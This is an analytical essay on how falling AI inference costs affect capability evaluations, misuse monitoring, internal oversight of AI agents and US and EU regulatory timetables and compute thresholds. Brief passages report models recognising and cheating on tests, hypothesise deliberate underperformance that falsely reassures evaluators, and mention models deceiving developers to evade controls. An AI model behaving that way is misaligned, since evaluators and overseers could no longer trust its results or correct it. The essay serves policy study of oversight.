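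The useful range may be narrower than that. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents can generally either do a task for less than a person would charge or not do it at all. AISI's results are compatible with this, because the additional successes cost at most $60 each, while 14 hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour would cost $1,680. If Cunningham is right, evaluators should raise their budgets at least to the price of a human expert and can expect to learn much less by spending more. This is a rule of thumb, since the expensive o3 run on ARC-AGI was an exception.

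A flat curve can also result from spending the money badly. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. On HealthBench, splitting the budget raised the chance that at least one answer would pass a middling mark from 50% to 78%, even though longer attempts had barely helped. In mathematics, it added only three points. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes web-browsing tests in which one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. An evaluator who sees no gain from a larger budget should try another harness, or several parallel attempts, before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

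### What evaluation costs

Testing has not become cheaper along with the models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a standard test stayed flat or rose, and testing some models on SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. Their data leave out newer tests with long agent tasks, which cost more.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 to run with nine models on nine tests, according to Hugging Face. That paid for one attempt at each task, and eight attempts would have cost about $320,000. Repeated attempts matter because agents are unreliable. On one customer-service test, an agent succeeded 60% of the time on a single run but succeeded on all of eight runs for only 25% of the tasks. PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent.

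Evaluators can save a lot on tests made of short questions, because one question in a hundred may be enough to rank models in nearly the same order as the full test. For agent tests, the best method known reduces the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Ranking models is also easier than finding out whether a model can ever complete a particular dangerous task.

Each extra year of warning multiplies the cost of an evaluation by 13 at the average rate. AISI's hacking suite has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each cost about $3,550 per model at $10 an attempt. To see what people who spend $10 an attempt will be able to do in a year, evaluators would have to spend about $46,000. Two years of warning would cost about $600,000, and three years about $7.8 million, if the extra spending still improved the model's results. A large developer could easily pay for one or two years of warning. Cottier suggests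 that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year.

Evaluators could spend less by reserving large budgets for tasks that a model failed on a small budget and that would be dangerous if it could do them. AISI is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, and to find the smallest budget beyond which extra spending doesn't help a model solve more tasks.

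Difficult test tasks are also expensive to make. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Details of one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026). METR warns that its software tasks give unreliable results for time horizons above 16 hours. More computation would not help an evaluator who lacks tasks hard enough to distinguish the best models.

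### A better report

METR (2026) describes performance as a curve of score against user spending. One score at a reasonable budget is enough if the curve flattens early, but if it keeps rising, that score describes only one point on it. In the following hypothetical report on a dangerous capability, spending includes all attempts at a task. The last column gives the time until a user with $10 per task could match the result.

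| Spending per task | Share of tasks solved | Within reach of a $10 budget |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4% | Now |
| $10 | 12% | Now |
| $100 | 30% | In 7 to 11 months |
| $1,000 | 45% | In 16 to 22 months |

Suppose the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 30% of these tasks. In a test at $10 per task, the model would solve 12%, so the policy wouldn't require them. The full table shows that anyone willing to spend $100 per task can already exceed 30%, and that many more people may be able to within a year. Costs can fall more than twice as fast as the formula predicts, so the report should schedule a retest about three months after release.

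The report should also say whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues estimate this from the last doubling of the budget:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

If the model in the table had solved 42% of the tasks at $500, the gain would be 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase in spending. McFadyen and colleagues treat a gain below one point as a sign that the curve has nearly flattened. All ten models they tested on AISI's hacking suite were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens.

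AISI and Irregular also suggest calculating the cost per success at several budgets. On hard tasks, this cost starts high because short attempts rarely succeed, falls as the budget grows, then rises again as money goes into attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is the best estimate of what a sensible attacker would pay. To compare agents with people, METR (2026) proposes the "expenditure horizon", the budget beyond which people become more cost-effective than agents. METR tried this measure on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

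This kind of data is practical to collect. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, with five separate sessions per problem, and recorded every scored submission. One long run can therefore give many points on the curve, although METR warns that an agent might work differently if it knew its budget in advance.

Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish prices and the resources used, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether a better result came from a technical improvement or from more spending. Publishing would also save money. Hugging Face points out that developers, universities and auditors often pay to run the same tests on the same models, and could reuse each other's results if they shared complete records in a common format. For dangerous capabilities, however, a public cost curve would also help attackers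 estimate how much they would need to spend to succeed. Developers could share those results with government institutes and publish only the budget range and the date of the next test.

### Access and time before release

Many evaluators cannot run such tests before release, whatever their budget. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they used to have weeks to study a new model and now had days. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limits.

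METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* indicates how long an evaluation takes. METR runs six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 in total. In theory this takes a day, but software failures, faulty tasks and checks for cheating extend it to at least one or two weeks. Large token budgets add more time. AISI's hacking suite has 71 tasks with five attempts each, so it would need almost 18 billion tokens if every attempt used its full 50 million. At a limit of 1 million tokens a minute, that would take 12 days. Many attempts finish early, so the actual time would be shorter, but still more than a few days.

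Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says these problems arise because developers grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. Chan also told Axios that models are getting better at recognising tests and cheating on them. Extra spending does not solve that problem, and a model that deliberately does badly could produce a flat curve that falsely reassures evaluators.

Some evaluators want to start testing models during training. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. Earlier access would also make expensive capabilities easier to test, because evaluators could begin near the first internal success and would have more time for long runs. They would still have to test the finished model, since later training can change what it can do.

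### Retesting after release

Users may learn to do more with a model after its release, even if its parameters stay the same. Goemans (2026) calls these improvements "non-model gains" and groups them by source, which can be more computation, better surrounding software or access to restricted assets such as biological data. The harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is an example of better surrounding software. Goemans argues that rules for individual models become less effective as more progress comes from non-model gains.

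A fall in price alone does not always require a new test. If evaluators have measured performance up to $1,000 per task and the model's price halves, they can use the old result at $1,000 to see what the model can now do for $500. A better harness or a new tool changes what the model can do with the same amount of compute, so they have to run the tests again. Retesting matters most for open-weight models, which people can keep improving for years. Developers cannot recall these models after bad results, but defenders can use the results to decide what to prepare for. Retesting matters less for an older closed model because the developer can withdraw it, and a newer, cheaper model may already pose a greater risk.

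By 2025, two developers' policies provided for some retesting. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new full assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting the best from a model. OpenAI's April 2025 framework provided for retesting when a significant change in how it deployed an existing model made the earlier safety report no longer applicable. Neither trigger was a fall in cost. Six months is also a long time for a new capability, since its cost falls about sevenfold over that period under the slowing pattern.

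Developers may also test only one of the settings they sell. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it did not repeat its safety evaluations for the "pro" setting, which uses extra computation in parallel. OpenAI considered the ordinary reasoning model's results a strong proxy. McFadyen and colleagues tested parallel attempts on GPT-5 and five other models and found that they added between 3 and 28 points, depending on the task, so such a proxy may work well in one field and badly in another.

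Noam Brown, one of the developers of Pluribus, gave a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference titled *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. He proposed updating developers' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of computation, and recommended plotting performance against computation. Such a policy would have to state the budget at which its danger thresholds apply, because the same model can be below a threshold at $10 per task and above it at $100.

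## What falling costs do to the monitoring of AI use

Evaluators choose how many tests to run, but a company that monitors its customers has to deal with every request they send, and lower prices bring more requests. At $100 a run, customers who spend $1 million on a capability get 10,000 runs. If the price then falls 13-fold in a year, the average rate Emberson and Roodman found, the same $1 million buys 130,000 runs. After a second year at that rate, it buys about 1.7 million.

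### Why expensive runs are easier to watch

At $100 a run, a provider could afford to have a person review every run. If each review takes 15 minutes and costs $15, reviewing all 10,000 runs would cost $150,000, or 15% of what customers paid. A year later, reviewing all 130,000 runs would cost $1.95 million, nearly twice what customers paid.

When the price is high, the provider also has fewer customers to keep track of. Someone who wants a thousand runs at $100 each has to pay $100,000, and a company would normally know who that customer was and what business they were in. A year later, the same runs cost $7,700, which many people could put on a credit card.

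Very large runs are also easy to notice. OpenAI's o3 preview cost about $456,000 to run on 100 puzzles, and few companies could have supplied that much computation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A few governments therefore have authority over most of the places where a very expensive run could happen.

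Much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top AI developers, though their share is growing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If only the top developers monitored AI use, they would miss a lot of it, and cloud companies would have to watch much of the rest. A cloud company knows who rents its chips and how many they rent, but it may not know what they do with them.

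A high price helps monitoring only if it stands out. An attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost $85, which would look like any other charge on a software company's bill. For capabilities like this, a provider can tell almost nothing from the amount spent, so it has to look at what the model is doing.

### When monitoring stays a constant share of spending

AI models do most of the routine screening of requests, and they get cheaper for the same reasons as the models they check. Suppose a monitoring model costs 5% as much per token as the customer's model and processes the same text once. Monitoring then adds $5 to a $100 run. If both prices fall 13-fold, it adds 38 cents to a $7.69 run, which is still 5%. If customers then do 13 times as many runs, the total cost of monitoring stays the same.

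Monitoring adds a larger percentage to the cost of a run if the monitoring model gets cheaper more slowly than the model it checks. This could happen if a provider needed its strongest model to recognise dangerous work by a small, cheap one. If monitoring still cost $5 a run after the price of the run had fallen to $7.69, it would add 65% to that price.

Developers' misuse classifiers have so far become cheaper to run. A misuse classifier is a model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers so that the system can block them. Anthropic introduced its first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), mainly to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That version increased the cost of computation by 23.7%. About a year later, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* put the extra cost of a new version at roughly 1%.

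Anthropic's first step towards the new version was to replace separate checks of the request and the answer with a combined classifier that looks at both together, which worked better but took 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, Anthropic then added a probe to screen every exchange first. The probe is a small classifier that needs much less computation and uses the internal calculations the model has already made while producing its answer. Only the exchanges it flags go on to the combined classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the system, reports that this arrangement needs 40 times less computation than sending every exchange to the combined classifier.

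A more expensive second check also lets the first one be oversensitive, since a false alarm from the first uses a little more computation but doesn't block the user. The new version refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real use, an 87% reduction from the original system.

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for requests related to computer attacks, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026. Two companies monitoring for different kinds of misuse have therefore found that cheap screening followed by a closer look is practical.

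The saving is large in dollar terms. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went on serving customers and the classifiers covered all of it, an overhead of 1% would cost about $50 million a quarter, compared with almost $1.2 billion at 23.7%.

Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. The same second-stage classifier would be a bigger share of the cost of running a small model. Covering more kinds of misuse would also add to the overhead, though probably not much if probes did most of the screening.

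### When people have to review the results

Software can block a request by itself, but a provider may want a person to decide whether to close an account or report someone to the police. The cost of that person's time doesn't fall with the price of computation. The share of spending that goes on monitoring is then

monitoring share = automated overhead + (share of runs that a person reviews × cost of a review) / (cost of a run)

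The second term grows as the cost of a run falls. In the table below, customers spend $1 million a year, automated checks add 1%, and a person reviews one run in a thousand at $50 per review.

| Year | Cost of a run | Runs | Human reviews | Automated checks | Human review, as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1 | $7.69 | 130,000 | 130 | 1% | 0.65% |
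| 2 | $0.59 | 1.7 million | 1,690 | 1% | 8.5% |
| 3 | $0.046 | 22 million | 21,970 | 1% | 110% |

Human review costs almost nothing compared with the runs at first, but after three years it costs more than they do. A provider can delay this by having people review fewer runs, but reviewing a tenth as many delays it by only about 11 months.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's coding agents suggests how small the share needing human review can be. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that a model had checked tens of millions of records of the agents' work and flagged problems within 30 minutes. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that about 1,000 conversations needed human review, many of them from deliberate tests. That is at most one in 10,000. At that rate, human review in the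 table would still reach 11% of spending in the third year. The share needing review could be higher for the public, which includes people trying to misuse the models.

More use can also lower the proportion of alerts that are real. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 runs in the first year are malicious, and the software flags nine of them along with 0.05% of the harmless ones. Reviewers see 14 alerts, nine of them real. If the price then falls and people make 120,000 more harmless runs, reviewers see 74 alerts, and still only nine are real. Malicious use would probably grow as well. If it grew at the same rate as other use, the proportion of real alerts would stay the same, but reviewers would have 13 times as many alerts to check.

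### How many agents there could be

Epoch AI has estimated how many AI agents the world's chips could run, which gives an idea of how much work monitors may face. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count an agent as one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits AI chip production, so the estimate starts from projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027. It converts these into a number of chips and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

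Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that about 30 to 170 million agents could run at a time using frontier models, or almost 2 billion using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because agents can run day and night, the frontier agents alone would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

These figures describe what the chips could support, and actual use may be much lower. Li and Bye say that delays in building data centres could hold back the hardware, and that nobody knows whether there will be enough demand for so many agents.

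If the agents did exist, automated checks at 1% would take as much computation as 19 million of the 1.9 billion cheap agents, which is a large amount but the same small share as before. Human review would be harder to provide. If each agent finished one task a day, and one task in 10,000 needed half an hour of human review, 170 million frontier agents would require about 1,100 reviewers on duty every day, and 1.9 billion cheap agents would require about 12,000. If the cheap agents finished a task every hour, they would require 285,000.

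The capacity to run agents is also growing faster than the usual measure of computing power suggests. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An agent's speed depends heavily on chip memory and the connections between chips, which the raw measure leaves out.

The effects of more capacity and better algorithms multiply. If algorithms also cut the cost of running a given task to about a third each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the same share of the world's chips could perform about 14 times as many of those tasks after a year. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because their estimate of algorithmic progress could include some gains from better memory. Either way, a provider that doubled its team of reviewers every year would quickly fall behind.

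### Inside the developer before release

Systems that screen customers' requests do not cover a capability before its release, when only the developer's staff and their AI agents can use it. In one respect, monitoring should be easiest at this stage, because the capability is at its most expensive and is used only within one company. But the company is monitoring itself, and outsiders know only what it chooses to tell them. The developer also has to watch for harmful actions by the agents, in addition to misuse by people.

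OpenAI monitors its internal agents in stages, much as Anthropic screens its customers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes, then a model that reviews what they find, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation before people respond. This monitoring takes enough computation to compete with other work for it. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2026 that the company had shifted a lot of computation to new monitoring systems and alignment research.

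In October 2026, METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported. A week later, OpenAI said it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

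These changes extend monitoring to an earlier part of the expensive interval, when the developer is still training the model, but they do not let outside overseers see that period. As a partial remedy, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out public measures of how well the company oversees its agents, how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its computation. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. If that happens, outsiders could learn of a new capability months before customers do, and could check whether anyone is monitoring its use.

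### On private hardware

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't monitor people who run the model on their own machines. High running costs limit the effect of publication for a while. Ord argues that open-weight models become somewhat less important if models need a lot of computation for each task. A person who has downloaded a model but can't pay to run it at length doesn't have the full capability. At $100 a run, a thousand runs cost $100,000, and most people would have to rent the chips, so the cloud company would at least know that they had rented them.

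After the cost falls 13-fold a year for two years, the same thousand runs cost about $590. Someone with a suitable machine could do them at home over a few weeks, provided the model fits in the machine's memory. Cheaper monitoring software would not help in that case, because there would be no provider to run it.

Provider monitoring therefore covers all outside users only until an open-weight model matches the capability, which happens roughly four to eight months after release, according to recent measurements. Monitoring remains useful after that because many people still prefer a hosted service, but anyone who wants to avoid being monitored can use the open-weight model instead.

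## How regulatory timetables compare with the fall in cost

Open-weight models match a new capability about four to eight months after it first appears, and even a quick legislature takes most of a year to pass a law. But some incident reports are due within a day, and in June 2026 the US government had two models withdrawn within hours.

If the cost of a capability falls by a constant factor each year, the share that remains after d days is

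share remaining = 1 / (annual factor)^(d / 365)

A cost that falls 13-fold a year drops by 19% in 30 days. One that falls 75-fold a year, the initial rate for a new level of performance, drops by about 30%. Over a two-year legislative cycle, a cost that falls 13-fold a year falls 169-fold. The table shows what remains of a $100 cost at the end of several legal periods.

| Legal period | Length | Constant 13-fold a year | Fast at first, then slowing |
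|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent incident reports (California, New York, Illinois) | 24 hours | $99 | $99 |
| Other incident reports (New York, Illinois) | 72 hours | $98 | $97 |
| Other incident reports (California) | 15 days | $90 | $84 |
| Government access before release (federal order) | Up to 30 days | $81 | $70 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (California, New York) | 3 months | $53 | $36 |
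| California's SB 53, from introduction to signature | Just under 9 months | $16 | $6.30 |
| Illinois's SB 315, from signature to the start of audits | 18 months | $2.10 | $0.73 |
| A two-year legislative cycle | 24 months | $0.59 | $0.29 |

California enacted SB 53 in under nine months. BillTrack50's *CA SB53* shows that the bill entered the legislature on 7 January 2025 and became law on 29 September. New York took longer. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it in December, and an amendment she had negotiated became law in March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, at least 18 months after it first passed.

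A capability that appeared in mid-2025 will have become very cheap by January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. But legislators have to write a law only once, and from that date the Act will apply to each new model from the start. For later capabilities, the fall in cost should be compared with the time it takes to apply the law to a model.

### What developers have to report, and when

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer of frontier models has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's amended text, from the New York State Senate (2026), sets the longer limit at 72 hours instead of 15 days, counted from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Illinois has the same limits of 72 and 24 hours,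 according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

Prices hardly move in 15 days, so New York's shorter reporting deadline makes little difference to the oversight window. The events that trigger a report matter more. California and New York define four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require some harm to have already occurred, such as a death after someone steals a model's parameters. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that discovers a dangerous new capability in a test, without any of these incidents, does not have to report it under these provisions.

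Regulators can learn about a capability earlier through two other duties. Large developers in both states must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk by the time they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they have set another reasonable schedule. These confidential summaries can reach a regulator before release, while only the developer's staff have the capability. But if a developer discovers a capability the day after it sends a summary, the next may be three months away. OpenAI took less than three months to match GPT-6 Astra with a much cheaper model.

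The California text requires developers to publish a new report for a new model or a "substantially modified" one, and developers set their own criteria for what counts as substantial. OpenAI's 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026 let users run the same model five times as often for the same money, but nothing in the California text would require a new report or assessment for that reason alone.

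Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring yearly audits by an independent third party. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, it takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement starts in January 2028. Yearly audits are too infrequent to catch a particular capability while it is expensive, since the cost of running a new one falls about 37-fold in its first year. They can still show whether a developer's procedures for finding and reporting such capabilities work.

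### Thirty days before release

The federal government has tried to get access earlier. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Those partners get the models before the public does, so the government may have access more than 30 days before general release.

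This period adds to the oversight window, because outsiders cannot buy the capability before release. It is also long enough for serious testing, such as METR's standard evaluation or a full run of AISI's hacking suite. But 30 days is the maximum under the order, and a developer could offer less.

An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for review, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the order, welcomes the cut to 30 days on the ground that 90 days is longer than a product cycle. That estimate seems about right for OpenAI, since roughly ten weeks passed between Astra and its cheaper equivalent. A 90-day review might therefore have delayed some models until they were nearly out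 of date, but it would also have given evaluators time to repeat their tests and defenders time to use the results.

The National Security Agency decides which models qualify under the framework, using a classified test of their ability to carry out computer attacks, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the agencies met their 60-day deadline of 1 August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that the government had still not published the result. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release. The framework also relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek. The open-weight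 models that recently caught up with American ones came from China, so the framework does little to delay when people can run a capability privately.

For American companies, taking part may not be entirely voluntary in practice. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system. The order itself rules out mandatory licensing, and an analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose it without authority under an existing or new act of Congress.

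### Withdrawing a model in a day

Export controls let the government act faster. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 the company received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company complied by disabling both models for every customer that day.

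The government later let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The episode lasted 19 days. A cost that falls 13-fold a year drops by an eighth in that time.

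A government can therefore act far faster than prices fall, if it already has the legal power to act and the model runs on the servers of a company it can give orders to. Neither condition depends on the model being expensive. The same order would have had much less effect on an open-weight model, because people who had already downloaded it could have kept using it.

The order took effect quickly, but it may not have removed the capability that worried the government. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, which had exposed a few minor software flaws in the example it saw. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. The company had an interest in saying so, and the government's side is hard to assess because, according to Anthropic, the order gave no details. If Anthropic was right,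 customers lost access to two models for nearly three weeks while the same capability remained available in other models.

### What a training-compute threshold measures

Most laws on frontier AI need a way to determine which models they cover before anyone has tested those models. They usually set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations in California and New York. The EU AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as many, to identify models with "systemic risk", whose developers have extra obligations.

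A common approximation for language models is

training operations = 6 × (parameters used for each token) × (training tokens)

Training Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/140 of the American threshold of 10^26. A model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after about 170 trillion tokens, but would cost about a tenth as much to run. A threshold based on training computation can therefore cover a model that is cheap to run, if its developer used enough computation to train it.

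The method is attractive because developers know roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, and only a few companies can afford the largest runs. Ord notes that regulators can target a handful of systems whose abilities are especially significant or uncertain, and leave most AI models alone.

But the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the computation for pretraining language models 2.7-fold a year, as estimated, and that the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli cites.

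| Years after the first model | Operations needed for the same capability | Operations in the largest training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^27 |

After a year, a developer could reproduce the capability with less than half the computation at which the California law applies. After about two years and four months, it could also stay below the EU's threshold. The newest models exceed both thresholds by a growing margin. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers fewer of the systems that have an old capability and a larger share of newly released models.

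Distillation may widen the gap. California counts the computation used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The text does not mention the computation that went into a separate, larger model whose answers the developer used as training data. On a plain reading, a small model could acquire much of a large one's ability and still fall below the threshold.

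### When users add computation after training

The threshold also doesn't count the computation used to run a model. In a Forethought essay of February 2025, Ord argued that this "threatens to break" the whole approach.

A model trained with 10^24 operations is far below every threshold mentioned above. Under Ord's rule, a tenfold increase in inference computation improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining computation. Running the model with 10,000 times the usual inference computation would therefore make it perform roughly like one trained with 6 × 10^26 operations, well over the American threshold. Such large multiples are technically possible, as OpenAI's o3 preview used about 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model.

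Using 10,000 times as much inference on a task that normally costs 1 cent would cost $100, so at first few people could do it often. If prices fell 13-fold each year, the same amount of inference would cost 59 cents after two years. Falling prices therefore make Ord's concern more serious for older models, because many more people can afford to run them at great length.

Adding inference to the legal definition would be difficult, because a training threshold classifies the model itself, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer used the model. Ord suggested covering all models above 10^26 operations, and also models above a lower number, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to make good use of long reasoning. He conceded that this would be more complicated and would blur the line between covered and exempt models.

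In October 2025, he reached a milder conclusion in a report for GovAI, an AI policy research centre. He wrote that inference scaling "complicates" compute thresholds, but that governments need not abandon them. Models trained with a lot of computation also improve with more inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be the ones with the largest training runs. With many methods, extra inference eventually stops helping.

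AISI's simulated attack supports this later version, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance levelled off and only a newer model got further. A model trained with 10^24 operations probably could not make good use of 10,000 times the usual inference on most tasks. A compute threshold is still a reasonable way to find the newest and strongest systems, but a model below it may be capable of more than its training compute suggests.

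Developers can also use heavy inference during training to generate better training data, and the EU counts this compute towards its threshold. But Ord points out that the threshold leads to oversight only when the developer puts the model on the EU market, so a company could greatly improve a model for internal use without European regulators knowing. He recommends requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. California's confidential summaries on internal use partly meet this recommendation.

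### Spending, revenue and capability

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the RAISE Act originally covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computation to train. The final law dropped the spending test and followed California's definition.

A spending threshold goes out of date faster than one based on operations. Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions: chips turn money into computation, and algorithms turn computation into performance. Better algorithms make both kinds of threshold outdated, and better chips add to the effect on a spending threshold. If algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year and chips 1.4-fold, the cost of training a model with a given capability falls 3.8-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that cost $100 million to train would cost less than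 $2 million after three years. Similarly, two years after GPT-3 appeared, the company Mosaic said it could get the same performance for a tenth of the price.

Revenue thresholds apply to the company, not the model. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Cheaper training lets companies below that threshold build models that only large ones could once afford. In California, a smaller developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still report incidents, but the law's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers. Because the thresholds use the previous year's revenue, a company that passes $500 million for the first time doesn't count as large until the following January.

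A capability threshold stays accurate however cheap the capability becomes, because it applies to any model that passes the test. The federal order uses one for computer attacks. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk because of what it can do, even if its training computation was below the compute threshold. Ord says California could not switch to this approach under its current law.

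Capability tests also have drawbacks. California's law lists what officials should consider when proposing new definitions, including whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training computation does well on the first two. A developer can't be certain of a model's capabilities until it has trained and tested the model, and the test results depend on how much the testers spend. Ord recommends that regulators assume a large inference budget when assessing risk, and the code of practice for the EU Act already requires developers to take inference into account.

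A capability threshold is even harder to predict when the tests are secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that the government may need to keep its attack tests classified. To let developers know whether to expect a review, it suggests adding a public screen, based on computation or capability, that officials would update over time. That seems a sensible way to combine computation thresholds with capability tests. Computation would select the models to test, and the results would determine what the developer had to do.

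### Keeping the rules up to date

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the government wants to control. A threshold meant to cover only the newest systems has to rise with the figures in the right-hand column of the earlier table, or it will gradually cover models that are no longer unusual. If the aim is to control a fixed dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall with the figures in the middle column.

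California's law provides for the first kind of change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model "so that it applies to foundation models at the frontier". That wording suggests a higher threshold, which would exempt more of the models with older capabilities. The legislature recognised this gap, finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

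The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to amend the law. If an amendment moved as fast as SB 53 did, a recommendation in January 2027 could lead to a new definition in January 2028. In New York, the responsible office will propose updates each year from 2028. It can already add reporting requirements by regulation, but the 10^26 figure is in the statute. The EU is more flexible because the Act lets the European Commission adjust the threshold through secondary legislation to reflect better algorithms and hardware.

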